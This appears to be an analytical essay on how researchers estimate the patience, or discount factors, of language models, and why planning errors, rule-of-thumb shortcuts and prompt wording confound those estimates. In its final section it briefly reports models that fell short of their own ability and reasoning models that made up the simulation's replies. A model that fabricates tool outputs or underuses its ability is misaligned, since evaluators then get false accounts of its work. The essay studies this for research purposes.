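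R = (1 − δ) × b + δ × (average of the higher of tomorrow's offer and R)

Suppose the benefit is 20 and offers are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The average in the last term is then 50 + R²/200, so

R = 20 × (1 − δ) + δ × (50 + R²/200)

A worker with a discount factor of 0.5 should accept any wage above about 39. This reservation wage rises to 76 at a discount factor of 0.95 and to 88 at 0.99.

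An agent told to maximize lifetime income, with a 1 percent daily chance of death, should therefore hold out for about 88. It will reject most offers, but a typical search takes only eight or nine days and the agent lives for 100 days on average. A job at 39 would bring in about 3,900 over the agent's remaining life, while holding out for 88 would bring in about 8,830.

Now suppose an agent accepts 39. That choice alone shows only that its reservation wage is no higher than 39. If it also rejects everything lower, its enacted discounting follows from the same equation, rearranged:

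δ = (R − 20) / (30 + R²/200)

This gives about 0.5, and dividing by the 0.99 chance of survival barely changes it. But the agent's instructions were to count every day's income equally, so we can't read 0.5 as patience unless we rule out mistakes that would produce the same number.

Weak lookahead is one such mistake. An agent that doesn't discount, but adds up income only for today and tomorrow, accepts anything above about 36. This threshold rises to 44 if the agent looks two days ahead and to 57 if it looks five days ahead. All three agents are perfectly patient, but the formula gives them discount factors of 0.44, 0.61 and 0.80, which cover much of the range that Cook and colleagues found.

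A rule of thumb can have the same effect. An agent that accepts any offer above the average of 50 gets a discount factor of 0.71, even though it doesn't weigh the present against the future.

### Did the models have a reservation wage?

Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit. This is a mistake at any discount factor, because rejecting such an offer pays more today and keeps open the chance of a better job.

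Cook and colleagues looked for a wage threshold in each set of answers, allowing for occasional slips. They compared two models of choice, one in which the chance of accepting changes at some wage and one in which it is the same for every offer. They counted the threshold as a reservation wage if the first model fitted better, the chance of accepting rose at that wage, and the agent made the wrong choice less than half the time on each side of it. The last condition is lenient, since an agent could accept 40 percent of the offers below its supposed minimum and still pass.

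The eight open models tested had 7 to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3, the largest, had a reservation wage almost every time. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted nearly every offer. Larger models generally did better, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi 4 (14 billion parameters) did far better than OLMo 2 (13 billion).

Two versions of Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning did worse than the ordinary version. This is surprising if the task needs careful thinking, and the researchers don't explain it. The prompt asked only for a yes or no, so it didn't encourage the ordinary models to write out a calculation. Finding a reservation wage means solving an equation, which a model might manage by writing out the steps but not in a one-word answer. Stronger models exist and may do much better.

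Even a clear reservation wage may not correspond to any discount factor. The analysis includes 1,080 reservation wages for Gemma 3 but only 874 discount factors. For Phi 4 Reasoning, the numbers are 758 and 324. In many of the missing cases, the reservation wage was below the benefit, which in the worked example would require a negative discount factor. Leaving these cases out makes the models look more patient, on average, than their full set of choices would.

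### One model, many discount factors

If a discount factor measured a model's patience, it should stay about the same when the benefit or the average offer changes, but the estimated discount factors varied. For a given model and prompt version, their standard deviation was typically 0.2 to 0.3.

Some of this variation was systematic. For four of the seven models with enough data (Mistral Small 3.2 and all three versions of Phi 4), the estimated discount factor fell when the benefit was higher and rose when the average offer was higher. The rule of accepting above-average offers would produce this pattern. In the worked example, the estimate for an agent following this rule is 0.80 if the benefit is 0 and 0.44 if the benefit is 40, even though the agent behaves identically in both cases. The rule also predicts lower discount factors when offers vary more widely, which no model clearly showed.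 Still, a fixed level of patience fits these four models poorly.

The wording mattered even more. Cook and colleagues noticed that many models recognized the job search as a textbook problem, which John McCall published in 1970, so they wrote two other versions with the same mathematics. In one, the agent sells a good in a market. In the other, it receives offers for a financial asset it owns, which pays a dividend. The table gives the discount factors their regression predicts for two of the three versions when the benefit is below the average offer and the other figures are at their averages.

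| Model | Financial asset | Job search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Both prompts tell the model to collect as much money as possible, so a model that did this would act the same way in each. The researchers suggest that the job version may reflect what the models had learned about McCall's problem and that the asset version may be closer to their underlying patience, though they acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. It is hard to see why either column should count as the real measure of patience, especially when OLMo 2 and Phi 4 change in the opposite direction from most of the others.

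*AI Financial Advice* (2026), by contrast, fitted a standard model of lifetime saving to a language model's recommendations and got a discount factor of 1.034 per year, which the study calls unrealistically high. It is as if money mattered more the later it came. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so they don't show that language models are impatient about jobs and patient about savings. In both studies, the discount factor had to account for everything about the language model's choices that the equations left out.

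### The missing response to the risk of death

As in any task that might end early, the worker's enacted discount factor is the worker's own discount factor, which measures patience, multiplied by the chance of survival. Cook and colleagues include this in their equations, but they don't report which chances of death they used or whether their published estimates correct for them. If the chance of death is 1 percent, the correction hardly matters. If it is 40 percent, an enacted factor of 0.5 would mean that the worker's own factor was 0.83.

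If the prompts stated chances of death between 20 and 80 percent, and the estimates didn't correct for them, then discount factors of 0.2 to 0.8 would be right for an agent maximizing its lifetime income. But the estimates would then have fallen steeply as the stated chance of death rose. Instead, they barely changed for five of the seven models and rose slightly for OLMo 2 and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus.

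The reservation wages support the same conclusion. An agent that is more likely to die tomorrow should accept a lower wage today. Yet for seven of the eight models, a one-standard-deviation increase in the stated chance of death changed the reservation wage by less than 2, with no clear direction. Reservation wages were typically about 200, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the average offer raised them by 24 to 48. The eighth model, OLMo 2, responded clearly to the chance of death but in the wrong direction, holding out for about 6 more when death was more likely.

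The weak response is good evidence that the models weren't maximizing lifetime income, but it doesn't show why. They may have ignored the number, but an impatient agent would also respond weakly. In the worked example, raising the daily chance of death from 1 to 5 percent should lower a patient worker's reservation wage from 88 to 76. For a worker whose own discount factor is 0.5, it should fall by less than 1, because that worker already gives little weight to future days.

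A much larger risk would make it easier to tell whether an agent takes the risk into account. At a 50 percent daily chance of death, the impatient worker should settle for about 29, while an agent that ignores that risk would still hold out for 39.

### Why neither success nor failure reveals a preference

If a better model took the same test and held out for 88, that would show that it understood the objective and could plan for it. We still couldn't conclude that the model is patient, because the prompt specified how much later income should count. In the same way, we learn nothing about an accountant's own saving habits when they follow a client's instruction to save for retirement.

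Failure isn't much more informative. If the agent takes the job at 39, it has either made a mistake or disobeyed. Disobedience would be strong evidence of impatience if the agent knew what it was giving up. An experimenter could check this by telling it that the job at 39 is worth 3,900 in lifetime income and that continuing to search is worth 8,830. If it then rejects the job, the original choice was probably a mistake. If it still accepts, poor planning is no longer a good explanation, though the agent may distrust the figures or may have misread the objective.

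A fully stated objective lets the experimenter test an agent's competence but leaves no room for the agent's own preferences. Without a stated objective, the agent can act on its preferences, but no answer is correct, so the experimenter can't recognize a mistake. For example, a reservation wage of 57 might come from an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 or from a patient one that looks only five days ahead. The experimenter can solve this problem by using the same task both with and without a stated objective.

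### Instructing an agent to be impatient

Experimental economists faced a related problem with markets. To check whether prices settle where theory predicts, an experimenter has to know how much each buyer values the goods, but can't observe this directly. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) set out a solution called induced value, in which the experimenter creates the values. For example, the experimenter promises a buyer $8 for each token the buyer brings back. The token has no other use, so it is worth $8 to anyone who prefers more money to less. A buyer who gets one for $5 keeps $3. Because the experimenter knows these values, the experiment can focus on how people behave given them.

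An experimenter can apply the same idea to patience by telling an agent to use a particular discount factor. The prompt might say that a dollar earned tomorrow counts as 95 cents today, a dollar the day after as 95 percent of that, and so on, and ask the agent to maximize the total. In the worked example, with no risk of death, the agent should hold out for 76. The experimenter then repeats the task with other factors, because an agent that always holds out for 76 would pass at 0.95 by accident.

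The table shows the reservation wages that three kinds of agent would have under four instructions. The second agent applies the instructed factor correctly but considers only the next five days.

| Instructed discount factor | Plans to the end | Lookahead depth of five | Accepts any above-average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 38 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 57 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 76 | 56 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 88 | 57 | 50 |

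At a discount factor of 0.5, the agent with limited lookahead is almost indistinguishable from a perfect planner, because what it overlooks carries little weight. At 0.99, it falls short of the perfect planner by 31. The test should therefore include factors close to 1, where planning is hardest.

If the agent follows every instruction, the experimenter moves to the second stage. The offers, the benefit and the rules stay the same, but the prompt no longer says how to weigh later income or what to maximize. It should still state the chance that the task will end early, so the agent doesn't have to guess. The experimenter must also start a new conversation, because otherwise the agent may keep using the last factor it received.

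Suppose the agent holds out for 76 in the open version, which implies a discount factor of 0.95. Poor planning is unlikely to be why it doesn't hold out for more, because it held out for 88 in the same task when told to use 0.99. But an agent that holds out for 57 both in the open version and when told to use 0.99 may be unable to plan any better. The 0.8 implied by its choices would then not be a reliable measure of its patience.

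The stated chance of death in the job-search study works much like an instructed discount factor. An agent told to maximize lifetime income under a 5 percent daily chance of death is in effect told to use a discount factor of 0.95. For most of the models, reservation wages hardly moved when this chance changed, so these models failed something close to the first stage. This is a strong reason not to interpret their discount factors of 0.2 to 0.8 as patience.

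Cook and colleagues also tried to change the models' patience without stating a discount factor. They assigned personas with different jobs, ages and personalities, which explained at most about 6 percent of the variation in the models' behavior. They also directly adjusted the models' internal activity, using patterns associated with patience or with tolerance for risk. This changed Phi 4's estimated discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. These experiments show whether the models' behavior can be changed, but they can't test whether the new behavior is correct because, unlike an instructed discount factor, a persona or an internal adjustment doesn't imply an exact reservation wage to compare it with.

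An agent may not use in the second stage the planning ability it shows in the first. Smith's buyers wanted the money, whereas a language model follows a discount factor only because it is instructed to. It might plan carefully under that instruction and answer with little thought when the objective is open. Including some offers below the benefit in both stages would help detect this, because accepting them is a mistake under any discount factor.

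The second stage also has the problems of underspecified prompts. An agent that waits for 88 may have assumed that the user wants the highest total, so the experimenter still has to ask how the agent interpreted the objective.

### How close existing studies come

The full design, with several instructed discount factors followed by an open objective in the same multi-step task, remains a proposal. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) came closest in *EconEvals*, where they used both stages to measure patience, but only in one-shot choices. They asked models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger amount after a delay of one month to five years. In some prompts, they said that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular annual interest rate, from 1 to 20 percent (yearly discount factors of about 0.99 to 0.82). They offered amounts just above and below the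 point where the answer should change, so that a rough guess wouldn't be enough.

All 15 models that took this test chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time. When the prompt gave no interest rate, the same models' choices implied rates from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices implied a rate of 11.3 percent, but it scored perfectly when told which rate to use, so its apparent impatience wasn't due to an inability to apply a lower rate. The job-search study can't support this kind of conclusion.

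Fish and colleagues also used two stages in a task with many steps, but they studied fairness instead of patience. Over 30 rounds, a model assigned four workers to jobs of different sizes. Giving the biggest jobs to the most productive workers earned the company more, while equalizing pay reduced its revenue by roughly 30 percent. The researchers first told each model to pursue only revenue or only equal pay. They then asked for both without saying how to balance them. All but one of the 16 models scored at least 0.92 out of 1 on the single goals. With both goals, Gemini 3 Pro Preview leaned toward revenue and the others toward equal pay.

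The method works over many rounds, but these high scores aren't evidence of deep planning. The researchers report that simple greedy algorithms also score above 90 percent on the single goals. A test of patience needs a task in which short-sighted strategies clearly fail, as they do in the job search when the discount factor is close to 1.

In an experiment similar to the first stage, Abels and colleagues gave models 24 different sets of priorities, covering their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They then inferred priorities from how the models played three games about shared resources. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, with exceptions that depended on the model and the game. Their statistical model includes a discount factor, but they didn't instruct the models to use particular values of it, which would be a natural next step.

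An agent that passes the first stage may still show no steady preference in the second. In the worker assignment task, Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.97 on the single goals. But when it had to balance them, every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8 on a scale from equal pay to revenue, so its average of 0.19 combines two different ways of acting. An agent in the job search could also hold out for 88 in some conversations and take 39 in others, and a single discount factor fitted to all of them would not describe its behavior in either group.

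## Do one-shot choices remove the need to plan?

In a one-shot choice, an agent doesn't have to foresee later moves, but it still has to work out which option is worth more to it. Researchers usually offer a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, such as $30 today or $50 in a year. The agent must pick one, and then the task ends.

One-shot choices make some of the four agents easier to tell apart. Suppose a prompt offers 4 points now or 10 points three rounds from now, and promises that the 10 points will arrive. The shallow planner doesn't have to look ahead to find the 10 points, because the prompt mentions them. The agent with the wrong deadline learns that the game lasts long enough to collect them. Both should now wait, while the impatient agent and the agent told to maximize this round's score still take the 4.

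Comparing the options in a one-shot choice can still be hard. An agent with a discount factor of 0.96 per month should value $50 received in a year at 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64. Few people can calculate that in their heads, and most have never settled on a monthly discount factor.

Choices about money can also involve some planning, because people can save and borrow. Someone who can earn 15 percent a year should take $100 today over $110 in a year, however patient they are, because the $100 will have grown to $115 by then.

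### Forced choices in a small language model

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* makes the strong claim that forced choice "isolates preference from effort, attention, and planning". The method also has a practical advantage, because the model answers with a single label, such as "a" or "b", and researchers can compare its internal activity at that moment across many prompts.

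The claim is right about later moves, but the study's own results show that a one-shot choice can still expose a lack of competence. The study mainly tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which answers without writing out its reasoning first. When the prompt asked it to choose between the six-month and ten-year investments for the greatest benefit over two years, the model only had to notice that ten years was too late. Instead, it picked whichever investment was listed first every time.

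The researchers also gave a related model, Qwen3-4B, a standard survey of 27 choices between money today and more money later. Its answers implied a hyperbolic discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment loses half its value when it is delayed by 400 days for the model and about 77 days for a person, so the model looked very patient.

That patience disappeared when the researchers kept the early payment and the delay fixed and varied the later payment, up to 20 times the early one, to find the exact point at which each answer changed. They found this point for 26 of the 27 questions. The average k was 0.076, about 30 times the survey's figure. A few extreme answers raised the average, but the median, 0.018, was also higher than the survey's figure.

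When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes chose the immediate payment over every delayed amount the researchers tried. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and the reason it gave was that immediate access to money is useful. At the survey's discount rate k, $620 in a week would have been worth $609 today. No single level of patience fits both results, even though neither task had any later moves to plan.

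### What the model's internal activity adds

Choices alone can't show whether the model encoded the two-year limit but didn't use it, or never encoded it. The researchers therefore examined the numbers the model's 36 layers compute as it processes text.

They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether the model had read a short-term or a long-term answer. The answers contained no words about time. For example, one pair contrasted "firefighting and troubleshooting" with "culture-building and capability development". The probe was 99.2 percent accurate at layer 26. But it was about 80 percent accurate at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so it could probably classify many of the answers by their wording.

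A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers used activation patching to see which parts of the model affected its choices. They copied the activity of one part from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer shifted. The largest effect came from attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of the text, in layer 24. Other processing blocks in layers 31 and 35 also had large effects.

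These blocks seem to handle the instruction more than the preference. They had strong effects when both prompts stated a time period, but when neither did, most of the effect came from attention in layers 21 and 22. Choices alone can't reveal whether a model picked the ten-year investment by default or because its prompt stated a long period. Internal activity might, but the comparison without a stated period used only ten pairs of prompts.

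The model's activity also ordered the stated periods by length, from seconds to centuries. The model had apparently encoded the two-year limit but failed to use it to rule out the late payment, which points to a failure of competence rather than a long-term preference.

The location of this activity doesn't show that it reflects patience, though. A probe of the same layers could also detect with 95 percent accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained errors, a task unrelated to time preference.

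Finally, the researchers tried steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activity while it runs. Adding the pattern associated with long-term answers multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Steering also changed the model's advice on handling an organizational challenge. The advice emphasized resilience and shared purpose when the model was steered one way, and immediate communication and knowing the deadline when it was steered the other way.

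This could be a change in patience or only in the kind of advice the model tends to give. The paper acknowledges that the pattern may include features that merely accompany temporal preference. A sharper test would steer a model that normally handles deadlines correctly. If steering changed only its patience, the model should still reject an investment that pays out after the deadline.

### Discounting without a delay

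Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) showed in *Complexity and Time* that people can produce the hyperbolic pattern even when nothing is delayed. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments and also "atemporal mirrors", which are immediate payments described in a way that requires the same calculation. The mirror of "$50 in 12 months" was "$50 shrunk 12 times", by 4 percent each time. The mirror paid out at once, so it was worth exactly $30.64 to anyone who prefers more money to less.

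Both tasks used price lists. Each row of a list offered a choice between a fixed payment, either delayed or shrunken, and a plain amount that fell by $2 per row. The row where a person switched showed how much they valued the payment. Everyone did 18 lists of each kind, in random order. The main comparison used only the task each person did first, which gave 254 people for delays and 246 for mirrors. People could earn real money from the mirrors, but the delayed payments, some of them seven years away, were hypothetical.

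In the mirrors, a correct answer always implies a discount of 39 percent a year, because 12 shrinkings of 4 percent leave about 61 percent of a payment. But people undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, so they seemed impatient over short "delays" and patient over long ones. Their implied yearly discount fell by 4.8 percentage points for every 12 extra shrinkings, compared with 5.6 points for every extra year of real delay. By this measure, the hyperbolic pattern was 86 percent as strong in the mirrors as with real delays.

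Fitting quasi-hyperbolic discounting to the mirrors gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias, even though every payment in the mirrors was immediate. People also tended to answer matching questions similarly in both tasks. The correlation was 0.34, which is high for a predictor of choices about delay.

Two other experiments support the idea that mistakes cause the pattern. In one, 645 people valued delayed payments and reported how sure they were of their answers. When people were sure of an answer and gave the same answer when asked again, their discounting declined with delay only 10 percent as much as in other decisions. In the other experiment, people became more hyperbolic when the amounts or dates appeared as arithmetic, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40. But these people also had a 25-second time limit, which may have caused some of the change.

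### Why people may still have a time preference

The mirrors are evidence that calculation errors affect the shape of people's discounting, but not that people are indifferent to delay. The experimenters set the overall level of discounting in the mirrors, choosing 0.96 to match their estimate from the real delays. Someone could truly discount by 4 percent a month and also make mistakes in applying that rate. The correlation of 0.34 also leaves plenty of room for real differences in patience.

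Enke and colleagues also found some present bias that the errors can't explain. They compared choices between money today and money in several months with choices in which both payments came four or six months later. People's implied yearly discount was about 4 points lower when neither payment was immediate. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised it by about 4 points. They therefore recommend measuring present bias by moving both payments into the future, not by fitting a curve to how value falls with delay.

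The errors can bias an estimate of patience in either direction. People look less patient than they are when the delay is short, and more patient when it is very long. An experiment with only one delay can't reveal this bias.

### Hard comparisons and the middle of the list

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer an explanation for the direction of the errors. In their model, a person gets a noisy impression of which option is better, and the impression is noisier when the options involve a bigger tradeoff. For two single payments, the ease of comparison depends on the ratio

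|A − B| / (A + B)

where A is the present value of the extra money from waiting and B is the present value of getting the smaller payment sooner. A ratio of 1 means that there is no tradeoff, because one option is better in every way.

Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.96 per month compares $40 in 60 days with $60 in 61 days. The extra money from waiting is worth $18.43, and getting the $40 a day sooner is worth about 5 cents. The ratio is 0.99, so the choice is easy. If the later option is instead $100 in three years, the extra money is worth $13.80 and getting the $40 sooner is worth $27.70. The ratio falls to 0.33, and the person is more likely to make a mistake.

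In a choice between two options, these mistakes are noise, and the person still picks the better option more than half the time. A price list turns them into a bias, because someone who can't tell how a delayed payment compares with the listed amounts will tend to place it near the middle. The table shows the effect when the list runs from $2 to $50 and an answer moves 20 percent of the way toward the midpoint, $26. The fixed 20 percent is a simplification, since Shubatt and Yang's model predicts a larger shift for harder comparisons.

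| Delay before receiving $50 | Correct value at 0.96 per month | Value after the pull | Yearly discount implied by that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $48.00 | $43.60 | 81% |
| 12 months | $30.64 | $29.71 | 41% |
| 84 months | $1.62 | $6.50 | 25% |

This person discounts by 39 percent a year at every delay, but the answers look strongly hyperbolic.

Turning the question around should therefore reverse the pattern. In an experiment with 302 people, Shubatt and Yang asked some participants what amount of money now would be worth as much to them as a given later payment. They asked others how long a delay would make a later payment worth only as much as a given amount now. The first group showed the usual hyperbolic pattern, while the second seemed patient over short delays and impatient over long ones. If people had fixed time preferences and made no mistakes, both questions would produce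 the same curve.

The format can even change which payment people seem to prefer. In another experiment, people usually chose payments like $8.25 in 30 days over payments like $27 in 750 days. But when they valued each payment separately by comparing it with a list of amounts paid today, they put higher values on the later ones. Shubatt and Yang still found some hyperbolic discounting in direct choices between two options, though less than in the lists, so they don't conclude that it is only an artifact.

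A direct choice between two options is a better measure of patience than a price list, but it takes many choices to average out the noise. Price lists may also mismeasure patience in language models. Mazyaki and colleagues had models pick a switching point among eight questions, and a model that can't weigh cents against weeks might pick one near the middle. That would produce a moderate discount factor that doesn't measure the model's patience.

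### Do language models make sensible one-shot choices?

Any agent that prefers more money should become more willing to wait as the later payment grows. If it dislikes delay at all, it should become less willing as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this with later payments of about $25, $55 and $85. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show the expected pattern. No level of patience explains a model that becomes less willing to wait as the later payment grows.

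*LLM economicus?* (2024) estimated discounting and similarly checked whether a model's valuations fell steadily with delay and whether it preferred some money to none. Its 217 questions covered delays from one month to 50 years, and every model seemed less patient than people. In the 27-question survey, the models tested seemed more patient than people. The two studies used different models, amounts and delays, so their results don't strictly conflict, but neither study supports a general claim about how patient language models are.

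A simple rule can also look like an extreme preference. Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 put timing before amount, but responded to amounts when both payments had the same date. An agent that compares dates first and checks amounts only to break a tie acts as if its discount factor were close to 0, though it may never have weighed the money against the delay.

### A mirror test for a language model

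An experimenter could test a language model with pairs of prompts like these:

- **Delay:** "Choose one. Both payments are certain. (a) $24 today. (b) $50 in 12 months."
- **Mirror:** "Choose one. Both options pay today. (a) $24. (b) $50 shrunk 12 times, where each shrinking leaves 96 percent of the previous amount."

In the mirror, (b) is worth $30.64, so choosing (a) is a mistake that costs $6.64. In the delay version, choosing (a) may be a mistake or may reflect a preference, because (a) is the right choice for an agent whose monthly discount factor is below about 0.94.

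If the model chooses (a) in the delay version and (b) in the mirror, it can do the calculation. It may be impatient, or it may be answering as a typical person would. If it chooses (a) in both, the same error could explain both answers. One pair of questions can't settle this, so the experimenter should vary the number of months and shrinkings and offer amounts above and below the correct value. For a $50 payment, that value is $48.00 after one shrinking and $7.05 after 48. If the mirror answers follow the same curve as the delay answers, the curve's shape is not good evidence about the model's time preference.

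The experimenter should run the two versions in separate conversations and give the model the same chance to reason in each. A model that can write out the steps may solve the mirror easily, but its success there wouldn't explain one-word answers about delays. It also helps to estimate the model's discount factor from its delay answers, then use it in the mirror, as Enke and colleagues did with 0.96.

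Passing the mirror test wouldn't prove that a model calculates when it faces a real delay, because the test supplies a rate, while in an ordinary choice the model has to find its own. The models Fish and colleagues tested almost always chose correctly when told which interest rate to use, so many of them would probably do well on the mirror test. But they might skip the calculation and answer out of habit when no rate is stated.

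Nobody seems to have published a mirror test of time discounting for language models. The closest test is in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which extends Oprea's experiment on lotteries. Oprea replaced each lottery with a guaranteed payment equal to its average value, so a 10 percent chance of $25 became a sure $2.50 that people had to work out. As a group, people still made the choices usually attributed to their feelings about risk. In the extension, language models did this task while playing people with different amounts of mental capacity. The task concerns risk, so the results don't show how models would value a payment shrunk 12 times.

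### When caution looks like impatience

A forced choice may also measure an agent's attitude to risk. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a pattern in several models' internal activity that tracked how cautiously they chose between lotteries. Steering the models toward risk-taking lowered the discount rate implied by their choices about delay, and steering them toward caution raised it. More cautious people, by contrast, tend to be more patient.

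Leng and Nguyen conclude that the models have learned a link between risk and patience. But steering could change the implied discount rate without changing patience. A cautious model might treat the later payment as less likely to arrive, which would affect its choices in the same way as a lower discount factor.

Caution can have this effect even when both payments are certain. Economists often represent risk aversion by assuming that each extra dollar adds less value than the last. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.6 per year chooses between $50 now and $100 in a year. If it values every dollar equally, the later $100 is worth $60 now, so it waits. If it values an amount of money at its square root, the $50 is worth 7.07 and the later $100 is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6, so it takes the $50. An observer who assumed that the agent valued every dollar equally would infer a discount factor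 below 0.5, although it is still 0.6.

An experimenter can deal with the doubt by promising that both payments will arrive. They can also correct for the falling value of extra dollars by estimating it from separate choices between lotteries, as Enke and colleagues did in one of their checks.

### From one answer to a long task

Even a perfect measurement from one-shot choices may not predict what an agent does in a long task. Every experiment in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* used a single exchange, and the paper notes that the model's internal representations may shift over a longer one. The monkeys' choices between two rewards predicted their foraging poorly, and one-shot measures have also failed to predict play in some games.

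Enke and colleagues cite studies in which people's choices about delayed money predicted their savings, education and wealth. These findings make the choices useful to measure, but they don't show that the choices measure patience, since people who are good at calculating the value of a delayed payment may also be better at saving.

In a long task, the agent has to work out the possible outcomes itself. A coding agent might say that it prefers a repair that saves ten hours next month to a patch that saves one hour today, then write the patch because it never realized the repair was possible. Its one-shot answer could accurately measure its patience and still be a poor predictor of what it does in a long task.

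## Can ability be measured first and then held fixed?

An agent that writes a quick patch may be unable to think of a better repair, or it may have thought of one and preferred the quick result. An experimenter can first test the agent's ability by giving it each part of the job separately, then see how much of that ability it uses in the whole job. The experimenter can also keep the job the same and change only when the reward arrives. If the agent then acts differently, a lack of planning ability is a poor explanation for the change, because both versions need the same plan.

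### Comparing an agent with its own ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took the first approach. By goal-directedness they mean how fully a model uses what it can do to pursue the goal it has been given, and they measure it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

Each score is an average over many attempts. The random score comes from choosing every action at random, and the full-ability score is the best an agent with the same abilities could achieve.

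Suppose random play scores 10, full use of the agent's ability would score 18, and the agent scores 14. Its goal-directedness is (14 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.5, so it achieves half of the improvement over random play that its abilities allow. If it scored 18, its goal-directedness would be 1, even if a more capable agent could score 25. A result below 0 means the agent did worse than random play, and a result above 1 means the experimenter underestimated its ability.

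Nobody can observe the full-ability score directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it using simulated toy blocks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks, which are between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The model isn't told the heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each reading has a typical error of 10 percent, and averaging four readings cuts that error in half.

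In a separate task, the model only has to report the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors there and used them to simulate the tower task:

1. Take the true heights from a real attempt, such as 9.5, 8.0 and 7.6 centimeters.
2. Add an error from the measuring task to each height. If the errors are −0.2, −0.3 and +0.3, the estimates are 9.3, 7.7 and 7.9.
3. Stack the two blocks with the highest estimates. Here that means the first and third, for a true height of 17.1 centimeters. (The best possible tower is 17.5.)
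4. Stack two random blocks for comparison. With these blocks, the average is about 16.7.

The researchers ran this simulation 10,000 times. The average height in step 3 is the full-ability score, and the average in step 4 is the random score. The actual score is the average height of the towers the model built.

In the other three tasks, models divided blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, built such towers despite random disruptions, or did all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most models fell short of their full ability, especially when they had to measure blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the measure doesn't seem specific to one task. Models that reason at length before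 answering often made up the simulation's replies, so the researchers couldn't test them properly, and the results may not apply to current models.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Taking fewer can be sensible. In one attempt with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, measured the two tallest three more times, and built the best possible tower, which more readings of the short blocks could not have improved. But most models did not arrange the blocks optimally. In another attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Its towers were worse as a result.

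### Why a shortfall is not proof of impatience

An impatient agent could behave this way. Measuring five blocks once more delays the finished tower by five actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, that delay reduces the tower's value by about 5 percent. The agent is right by its own standards to start building unless the extra readings raise the expected height by more than that.

A patient agent would also start building if it didn't realize how much the extra readings would help. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model can plan poorly and score lower on their measure if it doesn't see how the parts of a task fit together. They found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, such as measuring before building. But a model can know to measure first and still misjudge how many measurements are worth taking. In three of the four tasks, the researchers also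 had to add a hint before all the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The shortfall could also come from a competing objective. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more general form of this problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, noting that winning a tennis match is a different goal from winning it in under a certain number of minutes. Similarly, a model that took one reading per block may have been trying to build a tall tower and done it poorly, or trying to build a reasonably tall tower quickly and succeeded. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, although they accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory correct for limited ability.

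Two further experiments narrow the possible explanations for the shortfall but don't settle on one. In the first, the researchers led three Gemini models through the task one part at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall. But the researchers had also taken over some of the planning by telling the models what to do next. In the second, they told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, which suggests that effort is part of the explanation, but even with encouragement the model remained far below its full ability.

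Some models built a given pair of towers just as well when this was the last step of a larger task as when it was the whole task. Everitt and colleagues suggest that these models may become less impatient near the end of a task. But a constant discount factor doesn't predict this, because one more action reduces the value of the final reward by the same percentage at any point in the task.

The method also assumes that small tasks require less motivation than large ones. If a model makes little effort on the small tasks too, the researchers will underestimate what it can do. If the agent with a full-ability score of 18 could really have reached 20, its goal-directedness would be 0.4 instead of 0.5. In the extreme case, a model that never measures a block more than once, in any task, could get a perfect goal-directedness score of 1.

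Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the assumption, since the models did worse on the larger tasks and the length of the conversation didn't explain the drop. But weaker planning could also explain it. Another of their results counts against the assumption. Models with higher goal-directedness generally also took more readings in the measuring task, which the researchers treat as a second sign of goal-directedness. If the number of readings reflects willingness to make an effort, the task doesn't measure ability alone.

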